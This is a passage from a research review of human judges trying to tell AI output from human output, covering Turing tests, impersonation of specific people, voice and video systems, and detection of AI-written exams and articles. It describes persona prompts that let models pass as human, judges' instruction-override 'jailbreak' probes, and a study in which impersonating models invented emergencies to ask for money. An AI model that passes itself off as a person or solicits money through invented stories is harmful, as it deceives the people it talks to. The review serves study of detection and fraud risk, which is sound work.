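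Jones and Bergen reply that people differ from one another too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win most rounds because of their personality or way of writing. A machine can therefore outscore most people at seeming human, just as it might write better poetry than most people. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They leave to future work the question of whether rewards would make participants more discerning.

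Llama's overall win rate of 56 per cent averages two groups with different results, so it is weaker evidence of indistinguishability than it first appears. Students picked Llama as the human in 49 of 108 games and online workers in 90 of 139, a difference too large to put down to chance. The online workers were clearly more likely to pick Llama than the real person. The students' result fits a true rate of anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent, so they may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to identify the human.

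The students did better against all six systems. They chose the human in 61 per cent of their games, compared with 47 per cent for the online workers. The students shared a campus, and they also asked more maths and logic questions, while the online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions explains at most part of the gap.

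The age of the human rivals may also have mattered. The students averaged 21, close to the age of the character that the models played, while the online workers averaged 39. A student may fit a judge's idea of someone chatting online better than a middle-aged worker does. Jones and Bergen did not test this, but they found no consistent effect of the judge's own age.

### What the persona prompt contributed

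Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was half as high, and neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. Even the plain prompt gave the models a lot of help. It told them they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. It also contained the instructions for human participants, recent news, and details such as the workers' pay or the psychology department's current courses. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

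GPT-4o did not have the persona prompt in this experiment, so its 21 per cent is a poor measure of how well it can imitate people. In the earlier two-party replication, students judged it human in 77 per cent of games when it had a persona prompt. The test format also differed, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the difference.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and the two main models because they had done best in the exploratory study. The experiment therefore shows only that someone who tries many combinations of model and prompt can find one that most people mistake for a human in a five-minute chat. Language models in general might not pass.

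The prompts also depended on the researchers' skill. For the GPT-4 study, Jones and Bergen refined their prompt over many versions, using transcripts and verdicts from earlier games. In the 2026 paper, they respond that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially because it would admit to being an AI. They concede that more work should establish which features of a prompt make a model convincing.

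The scores without a persona also show how easily a small sample can produce a pass. Among online workers, Llama won 33 of 70 games and GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76. Jones and Bergen call both indistinguishable from humans in that group because neither rate is significantly below half. But Llama's result is consistent with a true rate of 36 to 59 per cent, and GPT-4.5's with 32 to 53 per cent. The students, who tested the same models with nearly the same prompt, picked them as the human only about a quarter of the time.

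### Why style outweighed knowledge

Judges asked mostly about everyday life. Besides making small talk, they asked about opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in half of all games, and in 19 per cent they asked the witness outright whether it was human. They rarely asked about knowledge or reasoning. The same was true in the GPT-4 study, where such questions came up in 13 per cent of games.

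The judges' reasons for their verdicts had a similar slant. They mentioned the witness's language, such as typos or a "humanly" choice of words, in 27 per cent of cases, and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Many said they just had a feeling. Modern chatbots are polite, and some judges thought ELIZA, a crude program, was human because they did not expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude.

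Judges sensibly gave less weight to knowledge. Any current chatbot can answer hard factual questions that many people can't, so a correct answer isn't evidence that a person wrote it.

The best evidence that style decided the outcome is that the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without improving its reasoning or adding background information that the plain prompt lacked. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial stylistic tricks can't fully explain the result, because to win half its games a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets, and those people have a natural style too. But in eight messages of small talk, the judge may have little besides style to go on.

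Judges who used either of two rare strategies gave the most accurate verdicts. Some typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random keys. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as an order to ignore them. Judges who asked about the weather or human experiences were among the least accurate, perhaps because models have learnt from a great deal of writing about these subjects.

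In the GPT-4 study, by contrast, judges who asked about human experiences had been right 75 per cent of the time. The two studies used different formats and mixes of witnesses, so the figures are not directly comparable. All these findings are also correlations. People who think of trying a jailbreak may be better judges anyway, and nobody has yet tested this by teaching the technique to a random half of the judges.

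It is also unclear who judges well. In the 2023 public test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. The 2024 experiment showed no benefit from knowledge, and in the 2026 studies neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's written answers. The findings may differ because a persona prompt hides the habits that regular users know. Participants in the five-minute games also got no feedback after each round, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. The transcripts are public, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of them to test software as the judge.

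### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Judges could end the five-minute games early, and the length of a game had little overall relation to whether the verdict was right. Judges did better in longer games against Llama and worse in longer games against ELIZA. These patterns are hard to interpret because unsure judges may have chosen to play for longer.

Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study in which every game lasted exactly fifteen minutes. It had 205 new online workers and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 received the persona prompt instead. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its 150 games, Llama 56 per cent of 151 and ELIZA 17 per cent of 95. After correction for multiple tests, GPT-5's win rate was above chance with borderline significance.

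GPT-4.5 had won 76 per cent of its five-minute games against online workers, compared with GPT-5's 59 per cent in longer games, but the drop can't be attributed to the extra time because the model changed too. Llama and ELIZA allow a better comparison. Llama's win rate among online workers fell from 65 to 56 per cent, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Chance could explain either drop alone, but the two together are weak evidence that the extra time helped the judges a little.

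ELIZA's result is close to what the simple model of independent messages predicts. Under that model, going from 8 to 22 messages should multiply the judges' sensitivity by √(22/8), or about 1.66. That would raise their accuracy against ELIZA from 73 to 84 per cent, and their actual accuracy was 83 per cent.

Llama's result does not fit that model. After 8 messages, the online workers already tended to mistake Llama for the human. If later messages had only added more of the same kind of evidence, they should have made that mistake more often, and Llama should have won about 73 per cent of the longer games instead of 56. Perhaps the longer chats revealed signs of a machine that do not appear in the first few minutes. The new group of workers may also have been better judges. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, which would also better show how well a model could sustain a long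 fraud.

### Group chats

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) tested group chats, in which nobody has the role of interrogator. In the study, 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted in rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many humans were in a room, and afterwards every member, human or machine, had to name the humans. The agents ran on four openly available models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the 405 billion in Llama 3.1 405B.

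Di Maio and colleagues report that people were 72 per cent accurate, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. This comparison assumes that a verdict counts as correct only if it names every human in the room and nobody else. The 72 per cent looks less impressive given that people were right half the time when they named somebody as human, and found 66 per cent of the humans.

If the accuracy counts each room-mate separately, these figures imply that about 28 per cent of the room-mates were human, so a judge who called everybody a machine would also have scored 72 per cent. The participants would still have shown skill, because they judged humans to be human much more often than they did machines (d′ of about 1.07), but not the nearly sixfold advantage over guessing that the comparison suggests.

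The agents also stood out by writing more. People wrote about five words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many, and each agent sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person. This left little room for the humans in a three-minute chat, so judges had less evidence about them. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing. Such small models are also a poor guide to how well stronger ones would blend into a group.

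### A test in Finnish

The studies in which models passed had used English and mostly American participants, and the researchers had written the prompts. Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models learn from less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games without AI, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

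In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test they ran in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and said which one the person had written. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, although the typical judge asked only five questions.

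Judges were right in 17 of the 36 final verdicts and wrong in 16. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the judges gave the lowest confidence rating. The result went against the researchers' preregistered prediction that judges would beat chance.

The result is still very uncertain. Of the 33 judges who decided, 52 per cent were right, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 35 to 67 per cent. If the true accuracy were 65 per cent, a study of this size would fail to distinguish it from chance about two times in three. Segersven and Henttonen nevertheless counted the model as passing because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance.

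The judges' verdicts after each question narrow the range somewhat. Of the 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. Averaged over the 36 judges, the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones was −3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −21 to +15. The judges therefore probably did not have a large advantage at that stage, though they could have had a modest one.

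The judges' explanations are more informative than the score. In 23 verdicts they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and two of those verdicts were right and 15 wrong. In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model's answer had a missing comma and a slangy verb form, and the judge took it for the human's because of its style.

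Judges were right more often than wrong when they relied on the known habits and limits of chatbots, but they gave such reasons in only 14 per cent of verdicts. Slang and missing commas misled many more judges, much as spelling mistakes had misled players of *Human or Not?* three years earlier.

Segersven and Henttonen also tried to reduce the researcher's contribution to the model's performance by describing the experiment to ChatGPT and asking it to write the prompt. Its prompt called for a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who gave short answers, hesitated, forgot details and sometimes dodged questions. It ruled out lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. At least for ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model, this counts against Bergen's suggestion to UC San Diego that models may be less able to work out what makes them seem human. But ChatGPT 5.2 may have learnt what to put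 in the prompt from published accounts of earlier tests.

The researchers added one instruction of their own, that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Judges therefore couldn't use length as a clue, though it had helped people recognise GPT-4's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A deceiver outside the laboratory would have no human answer to match in length. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they can't tell how much the instruction helped the model, and propose running the test with and without it.

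ChatGPT 5.2 appears to be the newest model that strangers have judged in a published live test. No such test seems to have been published yet for models released in late 2026.

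## Imitating a particular person and talking aloud in real time

It is harder for a machine to pass as a particular person when the judges are friends who know how that person writes. Speech adds a different difficulty, because a convincing reply also needs the right timing, tone and emotion.

### Friends imitating friends

Wellyanto and colleagues measured how well people can imitate each other before they tested a machine. In their Personal Imitation Game, three people who know one another share a chat room. One is the judge, one is the target and behaves naturally, and one pretends to be the target. The judge has up to ten minutes to work out which of the other two is the target.

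Ten groups of three students played three rounds each, changing roles every round. A correct answer earned the judge and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Judges found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent. The true rate could be from about 39 to 73 per cent, so the friends may have been guessing, even though the rounds averaged 64 messages. But judges who were right felt more confident (86 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100) than judges who were wrong (72), which suggests they were not only guessing.

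This weak baseline makes the machine's results harder to interpret. A machine might pass simply because almost anyone would, as with the version of PARRY that answered at random.

### A machine in the author's place

The machine imitated the study's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and drew on 434,085 messages from ten years of the author's chats, including some on dating apps. He also supplied a 2,400-word autobiography, personality test results and a description of his writing habits. Whenever someone wrote in the chat, the system searched the archive for the 50 most relevant passages and added them to its prompt. It took about 25 seconds to reply, close to the typical human delay.

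Twenty of the author's friends, all men, took part in pairs. They had known him for 2 to 13 years, and nobody told them that an AI was involved. In the first round, the system and one friend each pretended to be the author, and the other friend judged. The judges chose the system in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, each friend separately compared the real author with the system, and they chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

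Both results are compatible with guessing, but the study was too small to settle either question. Even if the true rates were 70 per cent in the first round and 65 per cent in the last, it would have found a significant difference from chance only about 15 and 25 per cent of the time, respectively.

The two results also measure different things. Beating a friend's impression of the author would make the system a better impostor than the friend, but to be indistinguishable from the author, it would have to win about half its games against him. It won 35 per cent, which is compatible with a true rate of about 18 to 57 per cent. Human impersonators in the student groups won 43 per cent, so the system may be worse, as good or better.

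More such games would not settle the question, because other things changed between rounds. By the last round, all the friends had already chatted with the system believing it was the author, and half had spent a round impersonating him. Some may have come to accept its style as his. The author was also answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each one. The study covered only one man, who helped build the system and recruited his own friends.

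The friends' comments are more useful than the scores. Several noticed that the system exaggerated the author's habits. It used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting three times in the same format, although its prompt told it not to repeat messages. One friend called the system incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't push back.

When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Some may have said so only because they were asked, and the researchers did not ask the same question after an all-human session for comparison. The other 14 apparently tried to identify their friend without considering that one of the players might be an AI.

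### What the ban on personal questions removes

The players had to stick to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Wellyanto and colleagues banned unrelated personal questions, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", because such questions would have made the game trivial. In the student groups, anyone who broke the rules lost the prize for that round.

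The ban helps an impersonator, because a real friend has shared memories that an impostor usually lacks. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but did not take up the reference. In another game it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the judge didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York. Outside the laboratory, anyone who doubts a message from a friend can ask about a shared memory, such as a birthday present.

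A system with a large enough archive about a person might find the answers to personal questions. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 participants chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, and then say which it was. The participants knew the purpose of the study and could discuss personal matters. Some chats started from a personal topic, such as a favourite vacation, and others from a general one, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

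Shi and colleagues imitated 12 people in two ways. They prompted large commercial models with a sample of each person's chats, and they fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each person's messages. Most versions could also look things up in a "memory", a set of summaries of the person's past conversations. The d′ values in the table follow from each system's score and the 71 per cent for real people.

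| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 71% | – |
| Llama, all available messages, with memory | 44% | 0.68 |
| Llama, all available messages, no memory | 42% | 0.74 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25% | 1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt and memory | 25% | 1.21 |
| o1, prompt and memory | 13% | 1.69 |
| GPT-4o, prompt and memory | 5% | 2.15 |

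The best system did not pass, because judges accepted the real person much more often. With a d′ of 0.68, judges would be correct about 68 per cent of the time in a side-by-side test. That is similar to the Personal Imitation Game, in which 65 per cent of friends chose the real author, although the rules were very different.

Most of the improvement came from training on the person's style. The memory raised the score by 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The prompted models had plenty of information about the person but sounded too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones sounded right but sometimes changed the subject abruptly. The computing for this method cost less than $5, so the main obstacle for an impostor would be getting the messages.

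The best system was no easier to detect on personal topics than on general ones. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), judges gave it 4.2 for personal topics and 3.2 for general ones, against 5.1 and 4.4 for real people. However, pointed questions are harder to handle than topics. The questions that consistently exposed the AI were about the present, such as where the person was at that moment or what had happened in the latest Super Bowl halftime show. A model with web access could now answer the halftime show question, but an archive of old messages would not reveal where the person was. Asking "Are you AI?" failed, and attempts to override the model's instructions were unreliable, although they were among the most accurate strategies in Jones and Bergen's three-party games.

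The judges took the real person for an AI in 29 per cent of chats, about as often as strangers had mistaken people for bots in *Human or Not?*. Judges who often texted the person were more accurate, as were those with more experience of AI, but even siblings and close friends struggled if they seldom texted. Accuracy did not improve over successive rounds, even though the researchers revealed the partner's identity after every chat. Each round brought a new partner, so what judges learned from one chat may not have applied to the next.

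Shi and colleagues also found that every model they tried would eventually invent an emergency to ask for money. In their example, Claude plays an injured driver who asks a mother for help with medical bills. The study did not test whether people would pay.

### Acquaintances and strangers

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters that the judge knows the person being imitated, by giving friends and strangers the same task. A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five imitations on a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B. For 60 questions about daily life or personal opinions, judges ranked the volunteer's real answer and the five imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Another five were strangers who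 had only a short profile covering the volunteer's education, work and demographic details.

The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation, and it ranked significantly higher than the best imitation (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred some of the imitations to the real answer. Their favourite came from an ordinary model that looked up old messages but wasn't trained in the volunteer's style. The friends ranked that kind of imitation among the worst.

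The strangers could not know how the volunteer wrote, so they probably chose whatever sounded plausible for someone with that profile. Guo and colleagues treat this as a test of general human-likeness, but nobody asked the strangers whether an answer came from a human. The reversal between the two groups is striking, but its size is uncertain because the rankings came from only twelve judges and concerned one volunteer, and the significance tests treat every ranking as independent.

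Fine-tuning the imitations helped most with everyday chat, and having them look up old messages helped most with opinions. When asked about favourite films, for instance, the fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the right style, while the model that looked up old messages named *The Lord of the Rings* in less personal wording. The friends preferred systems that combined the two methods.

Judges saw single answers and could not ask follow-up questions, so a live conversation might have exposed the imitations more quickly. Guo and colleagues' results for strangers still matter for fraud, because a bank clerk who knows a customer only from a file is in much the same position as those strangers and may be easier to fool than the customer's friends.

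### Listening to spoken conversations

Speech-to-speech systems answer spoken messages aloud. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several Chinese systems. In a recording studio, 28 people from ten countries and regions held conversations with the systems in English or Chinese, usually lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Other people later listened to the recordings in an online game and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements.

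Listeners judged real people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. No system came close to 50 per cent, the threshold that Li and colleagues set for passing. The best score was 31 per cent, for Kimi K1.5 in English, and the worst was 7 per cent, for Qwen3 in English.

The English figures are rough because they rest on few judgements. Across both languages, listeners recognised people as human about 71 per cent of the time. This is so close to the Chinese figure that only about one in eighteen of the judgements of people, or roughly 50, can have been in English. Each system's score in each language rests on nine recordings, so the ranking of the systems means little. The systems' overall failure to pass as human is much clearer. Across both languages, listeners took them for human about 16 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. In a side-by-side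 test, such listeners would pick out the human about 86 per cent of the time.

This failure is more convincing because much of the preparation of the recordings favoured the machines. In most of the conversations, the researchers gave the system a human role and told it not to mention its identity, and they discarded recordings in which it did. They evened out the pauses so that slow replies would not reveal a system. They also removed many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because most systems could not interrupt. But the prompts were simple and, unlike Jones and Bergen, the researchers did not search for the most convincing one.

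Judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that such tests may become harder for machines to pass as the public gains experience. But about two thirds of the recordings contained a machine voice, so experienced judges may have scored higher partly because they were more inclined to answer "machine".

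### Why the voices sounded artificial

To find out what made the systems recognizable as machines, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 qualities, from 1 (like a machine) to 5 (like a human).

| Group | Qualities rated | How the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Content and habits of speech | Memory, logic, pronunciation, switching languages, vague wording, fillers such as "um", implied meaning | Close to human on memory, logic and pronunciation, but too precise and with few fillers |
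| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, non-verbal sounds | Mechanical rhythm, with weak or misplaced stress |
| Traces of a body | Breath and mouth noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent | Speech too clean, with few breath sounds |
| Persona | Excessive agreement, written style | Too much praise, thanks and apology, in formal language |
| Emotion | Emotion in the words, emotion in the voice | Both weak, the voice more so |

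Li and colleagues conclude that the systems fail on delivery, emotion and persona, and that understanding is no longer the bottleneck. For example, if someone said they planned to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might reply that this was an amazing and fantastic choice.

The students gave their ratings without knowing which speakers were machines, but three experts who did know then reviewed the ratings and changed 29 per cent of them, by about two points on average. The experts may have moved some ratings towards what they expected of a machine.

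A second comparison supports the conclusion about delivery. The researchers also used two speech synthesis programs to turn written dialogues, some of them lightly edited human conversations, into audio. Listeners judged these recordings human no more than 38 per cent of the time, even though the words were human-like, so a good script was not enough. Most of the live systems scored lower still, which suggests that they had problems besides the voice, although differences between the voice programs could also have contributed.

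The recordings also contained clues that people missed. A program that Li and colleagues trained on the 18 ratings classified 96 per cent of the test recordings correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the human judges.

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between four systems' scores on an audio reasoning test and how often they passed as human. Four systems are too few to rule out a strong relationship, in either direction, between capability and sounding human.

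### Newer voice and video systems

Companies have since released newer voice systems. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) measured how OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni respond to the sound of a speaker's voice. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people would take these systems for human.

The newest result comes from Tavus, which makes AI for video calls and tested its own Griffin model. In October 2026 the company announced that 48 per cent of people (26 of 54) believed they had been talking to a real person after a one-minute call. They had not been told beforehand what they were talking to. Only 2.4 per cent had believed the same of the company's previous system, according to 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

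Griffin can listen and talk at the same time, so it can nod along or interrupt, which most of the systems in Li and colleagues' study could not do. Unlike the judges in that study, the callers took part in the conversation and could see a face as well as hear a voice. If the two tests are at all comparable, the technology has improved a great deal in a year.

With 54 callers, however, the true rate could be from about 35 to 61 per cent. The article also doesn't report how often callers recognised a real person in the same kind of call. If they did so 90 per cent of the time, the 48 per cent result would imply a d′ of about 1.3, and callers would usually pick out the human in a side-by-side comparison. If they did so 60 per cent of the time, d′ would be only about 0.3. Tavus has so far given access only to a small group of trusted testers because, it says, people could too easily mistake the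 model for a human.

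## Telling AI essays, exam answers and articles from human ones

A reader who suspects that an AI wrote an essay cannot test the suspicion by asking questions, as a judge in a live chat can. But an essay usually contains far more text than eight short messages, and the reader can reread it. Judges of written work have scored anywhere from chance to near-perfect accuracy, depending largely on whether they knew that an AI might be involved and how much experience they had with AI writing.

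### Invented students at the University of Reading

In the summer of 2023, researchers secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading in England (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). They set up accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 AI scripts across five modules, in which real students submitted 1,134. Students took the exams at home, with access to books and the internet. Three modules required four short answers of up to 200 words each, and two required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt and submitted its answers almost unchanged.

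The markers did not know about the study. They flagged only 4 of the 63 AI scripts for any kind of suspected misconduct, so they missed 94 per cent. Two of the four flags mentioned AI. With so few scripts, the true flagging rate could be from about 2.5 to 15 per cent.

The AI scripts also scored higher than the real students' scripts, by an average of just over half a degree class, or a little more than 5 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of real scripts scored higher than the typical AI script in the same module.

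Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4 per cent chance that the AI would outperform the students. This is the chance that the median grade of all the AI scripts in a module would be higher than the median of an equally large random group of students, averaged over the five modules. It is not the chance that one AI script would beat one student's. In four modules, the AI median was higher in nearly every comparison.

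In the fifth, a final-year essay module, they did so only 19 per cent of the time, and their grades were towards the lower end of the students' range. This fits the idea that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but Scarfe and colleagues are wary of that conclusion because they submitted only three scripts. Three scripts of ordinary student quality would do that badly by chance about one time in five.

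### The missing false alarms

The markers missed 94 per cent of the AI scripts, but the study does not report how many real scripts they flagged, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If they also flagged 6 per cent of the real scripts, they could not tell the two kinds apart. If they flagged only 0.5 per cent, or about six scripts, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.05, enough to pick out the AI script from a pair of one AI and one real script about 77 per cent of the time.

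Counting the flags on real students' scripts would not have fully settled the matter, because some of those students had probably used AI too. Scarfe and colleagues think such use was widespread. A flag on a real student's script might have been correct, and some grades in the comparison group may have been partly for ChatGPT's work.

A marker with only a vague doubt also has good reason not to flag a script, because flagging sends it to a second reader and may lead to a misconduct case. Nearly all the markers knew that students might use AI to cheat, and the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course and references that did not support the claims. But they had no reason to expect that one script in twenty came from an invented student.

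The result is therefore good evidence that a student who submitted unedited GPT-4 answers in 2023 was unlikely to get into trouble, but much weaker evidence about whether the same markers could have spotted the AI answers if asked to look for them.

### Readers who were looking for AI

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 participants to tell human from AI writing, using 500 texts from ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. After the researchers removed poor-quality responses, about 59 per cent of the remaining 7,943 judgements were correct. Guessing could not plausibly produce that figure with so many judgements. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". If that bias was negligible, their d′ was about 0.46, which would give 63 per cent correct in a side-by-side test.

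Accuracy varied with the genre and the model that wrote the text. Participants found structured and factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres. The 59 per cent average therefore depends on the mix of texts in the study.

Results can vary greatly between genres. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 students and researchers who knew language models well judged texts from 16 collections in nine languages. One judge was right about every pair of Russian news articles, while another was right about only 50.7 per cent of pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts, hardly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia is hard because models have memorised so much of it. However, many collections had only one judge, so the differences between genres may be partly due to differences in the judges' ability.

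More capable models sometimes wrote text that was easier to recognise as AI-generated. An Italian judge picked out the human news article 88 per cent of the time when it was paired with one from Anita, a small model adapted to Italian, and 100 per cent of the time when it was paired with one from GPT-4o.

People often have poor reasons for judging a text to be AI or human. Kalashnikova and colleagues let participants choose descriptions to justify their answers. Participants were more likely to label a text "AI" if it seemed monotonous or incoherent, but the descriptions they chose had very little to do with whether they were right.

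In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that their 1,054 participants could not, on average, reliably distinguish human news articles from those of six language models, some of them small. Each participant made only about two judgements. Those who reported more expertise in the field were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), so some participants could probably tell the difference.

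### Teachers and lecturers

Teachers might do better than the general public because they know how students write. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested this with essays on whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. The human essays came from German and Swiss pupils writing in English as a foreign language. The researchers had ChatGPT write one weak essay and one good one to the same official marking standards.

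In the first study, 89 trainee teachers in Germany judged two essays by pupils and two by ChatGPT. In the second, 200 participants, mostly practising teachers and all native speakers of English, judged the same ChatGPT essays alongside two pupils' essays chosen at random. The d′ values are calculated from the percentages.

| Judges | Essays | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Weak | 40.2% | 46.3% | −0.16 |
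| Trainees | Good | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.09 |
| Experienced teachers | Weak | 11.0% | 17.0% | −0.27 |
| Experienced teachers | Good | 64.5% | 37.0% | 0.70 |

Only the last row shows a clear ability to tell the essays apart. The negative values are small enough to be due to chance. Experienced teachers attributed most weak essays to pupils, and 89 per cent of the teachers mistook ChatGPT's weak essay for a pupil's. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the teachers did not realise an AI can write badly on request.

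Experience may not fully explain why the second group did better with good essays. The researchers told the trainees that half the essays came from an AI, but told the experienced teachers only that some did. The two groups also differed in their command of English and read different pupils' essays. Everyone judged the same two ChatGPT essays, so the 64.5 per cent measures how recognisable one particular essay was.

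Both groups were overconfident. The trainees were about 77 per cent confident on average but were right 49 per cent of the time. The experienced teachers were about 80 per cent confident on average but were right 55 per cent of the time.

Other studies of educators have found somewhat more skill. In *DEDICAITE*, 295 university teachers each judged whether a text was by a student or by ChatGPT-4.0. They recognised 58 per cent of the AI texts and 72 per cent of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.79. Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) showed 69 high school teachers pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and 70 per cent of their choices were right. Pairs are easier to judge, so this corresponds to a d′ of 0.74, about the same as for the university teachers. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly identified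 the source of 2.7 texts out of 4 on average, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

Judges this good would still put honest students at risk of false accusation. If AI wrote 10 of the 100 essays in a class, a lecturer judging at the rates in *DEDICAITE* would suspect about 6 of those 10 and about 25 of the 90 that students wrote themselves.

In *DEDICAITE*, giving teachers detailed written instructions on the linguistic signs of AI authorship made little difference overall. The detection rate was 66 per cent among teachers who received the instructions and 63.8 per cent among those who did not, and the difference was not significant. Among teachers from outside the humanities, 75 per cent were right with the instructions and 59 per cent without. Humanities scholars with the instructions must have done worse than those without, since the overall rates were so close, but chance may explain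 part of both differences.

Working with language professionally does not guarantee that someone can identify AI text either. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) asked 69 translators to judge three short stories in Italian, two of them by ChatGPT-4o. The average ratings were inconclusive, but 16.2 per cent of the translators told the AI stories from the human one, more than chance would explain.

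### People who write with AI

People who regularly use AI for writing have had the best human results at telling AI articles from human ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written English non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Each of five experiments used 30 articles from American publications, such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and 30 that a language model had written from the same titles and subtitles. The judges saw the articles one at a time in random order, didn't know that they came in pairs, and had to explain every verdict.

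In the first experiment, four judges who never used language models, or never used them for writing, correctly identified 56.7 per cent of GPT-4o's articles. They also called about 52 per cent of the human articles AI, so they were close to guessing (a d′ of about 0.1). Five judges who often wrote or edited with AI correctly identified an average of 92.7 per cent of the AI articles and called only 3.3 per cent of the human ones AI. Their d′ was about 3.3, far higher than that of any other group of human judges described so far.

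Russell and colleagues call these five people experts, although nobody had trained them or told them which of their answers were wrong. Their majority vote was even more accurate than their individual verdicts. Across all five experiments, the majority misjudged only one of 300 articles, mistaking an AI article for a human one.

Non-experts took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, while experts knew the particular words that models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations, sentence structure in 36 per cent, and grammar and originality in about a quarter each. They also noticed lists that always had three items and quotations in which every speaker sounded like the rest of the article. One expert watched for names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles.

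Such clues can mislead when a model or a human writer departs from the usual pattern. One expert who relied heavily on vocabulary caught 96.7 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and mistook no human articles for AI. When the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which this expert had never used, the expert caught 80 per cent and mistook 30 per cent of the human articles for AI.

### Newer models and disguised text

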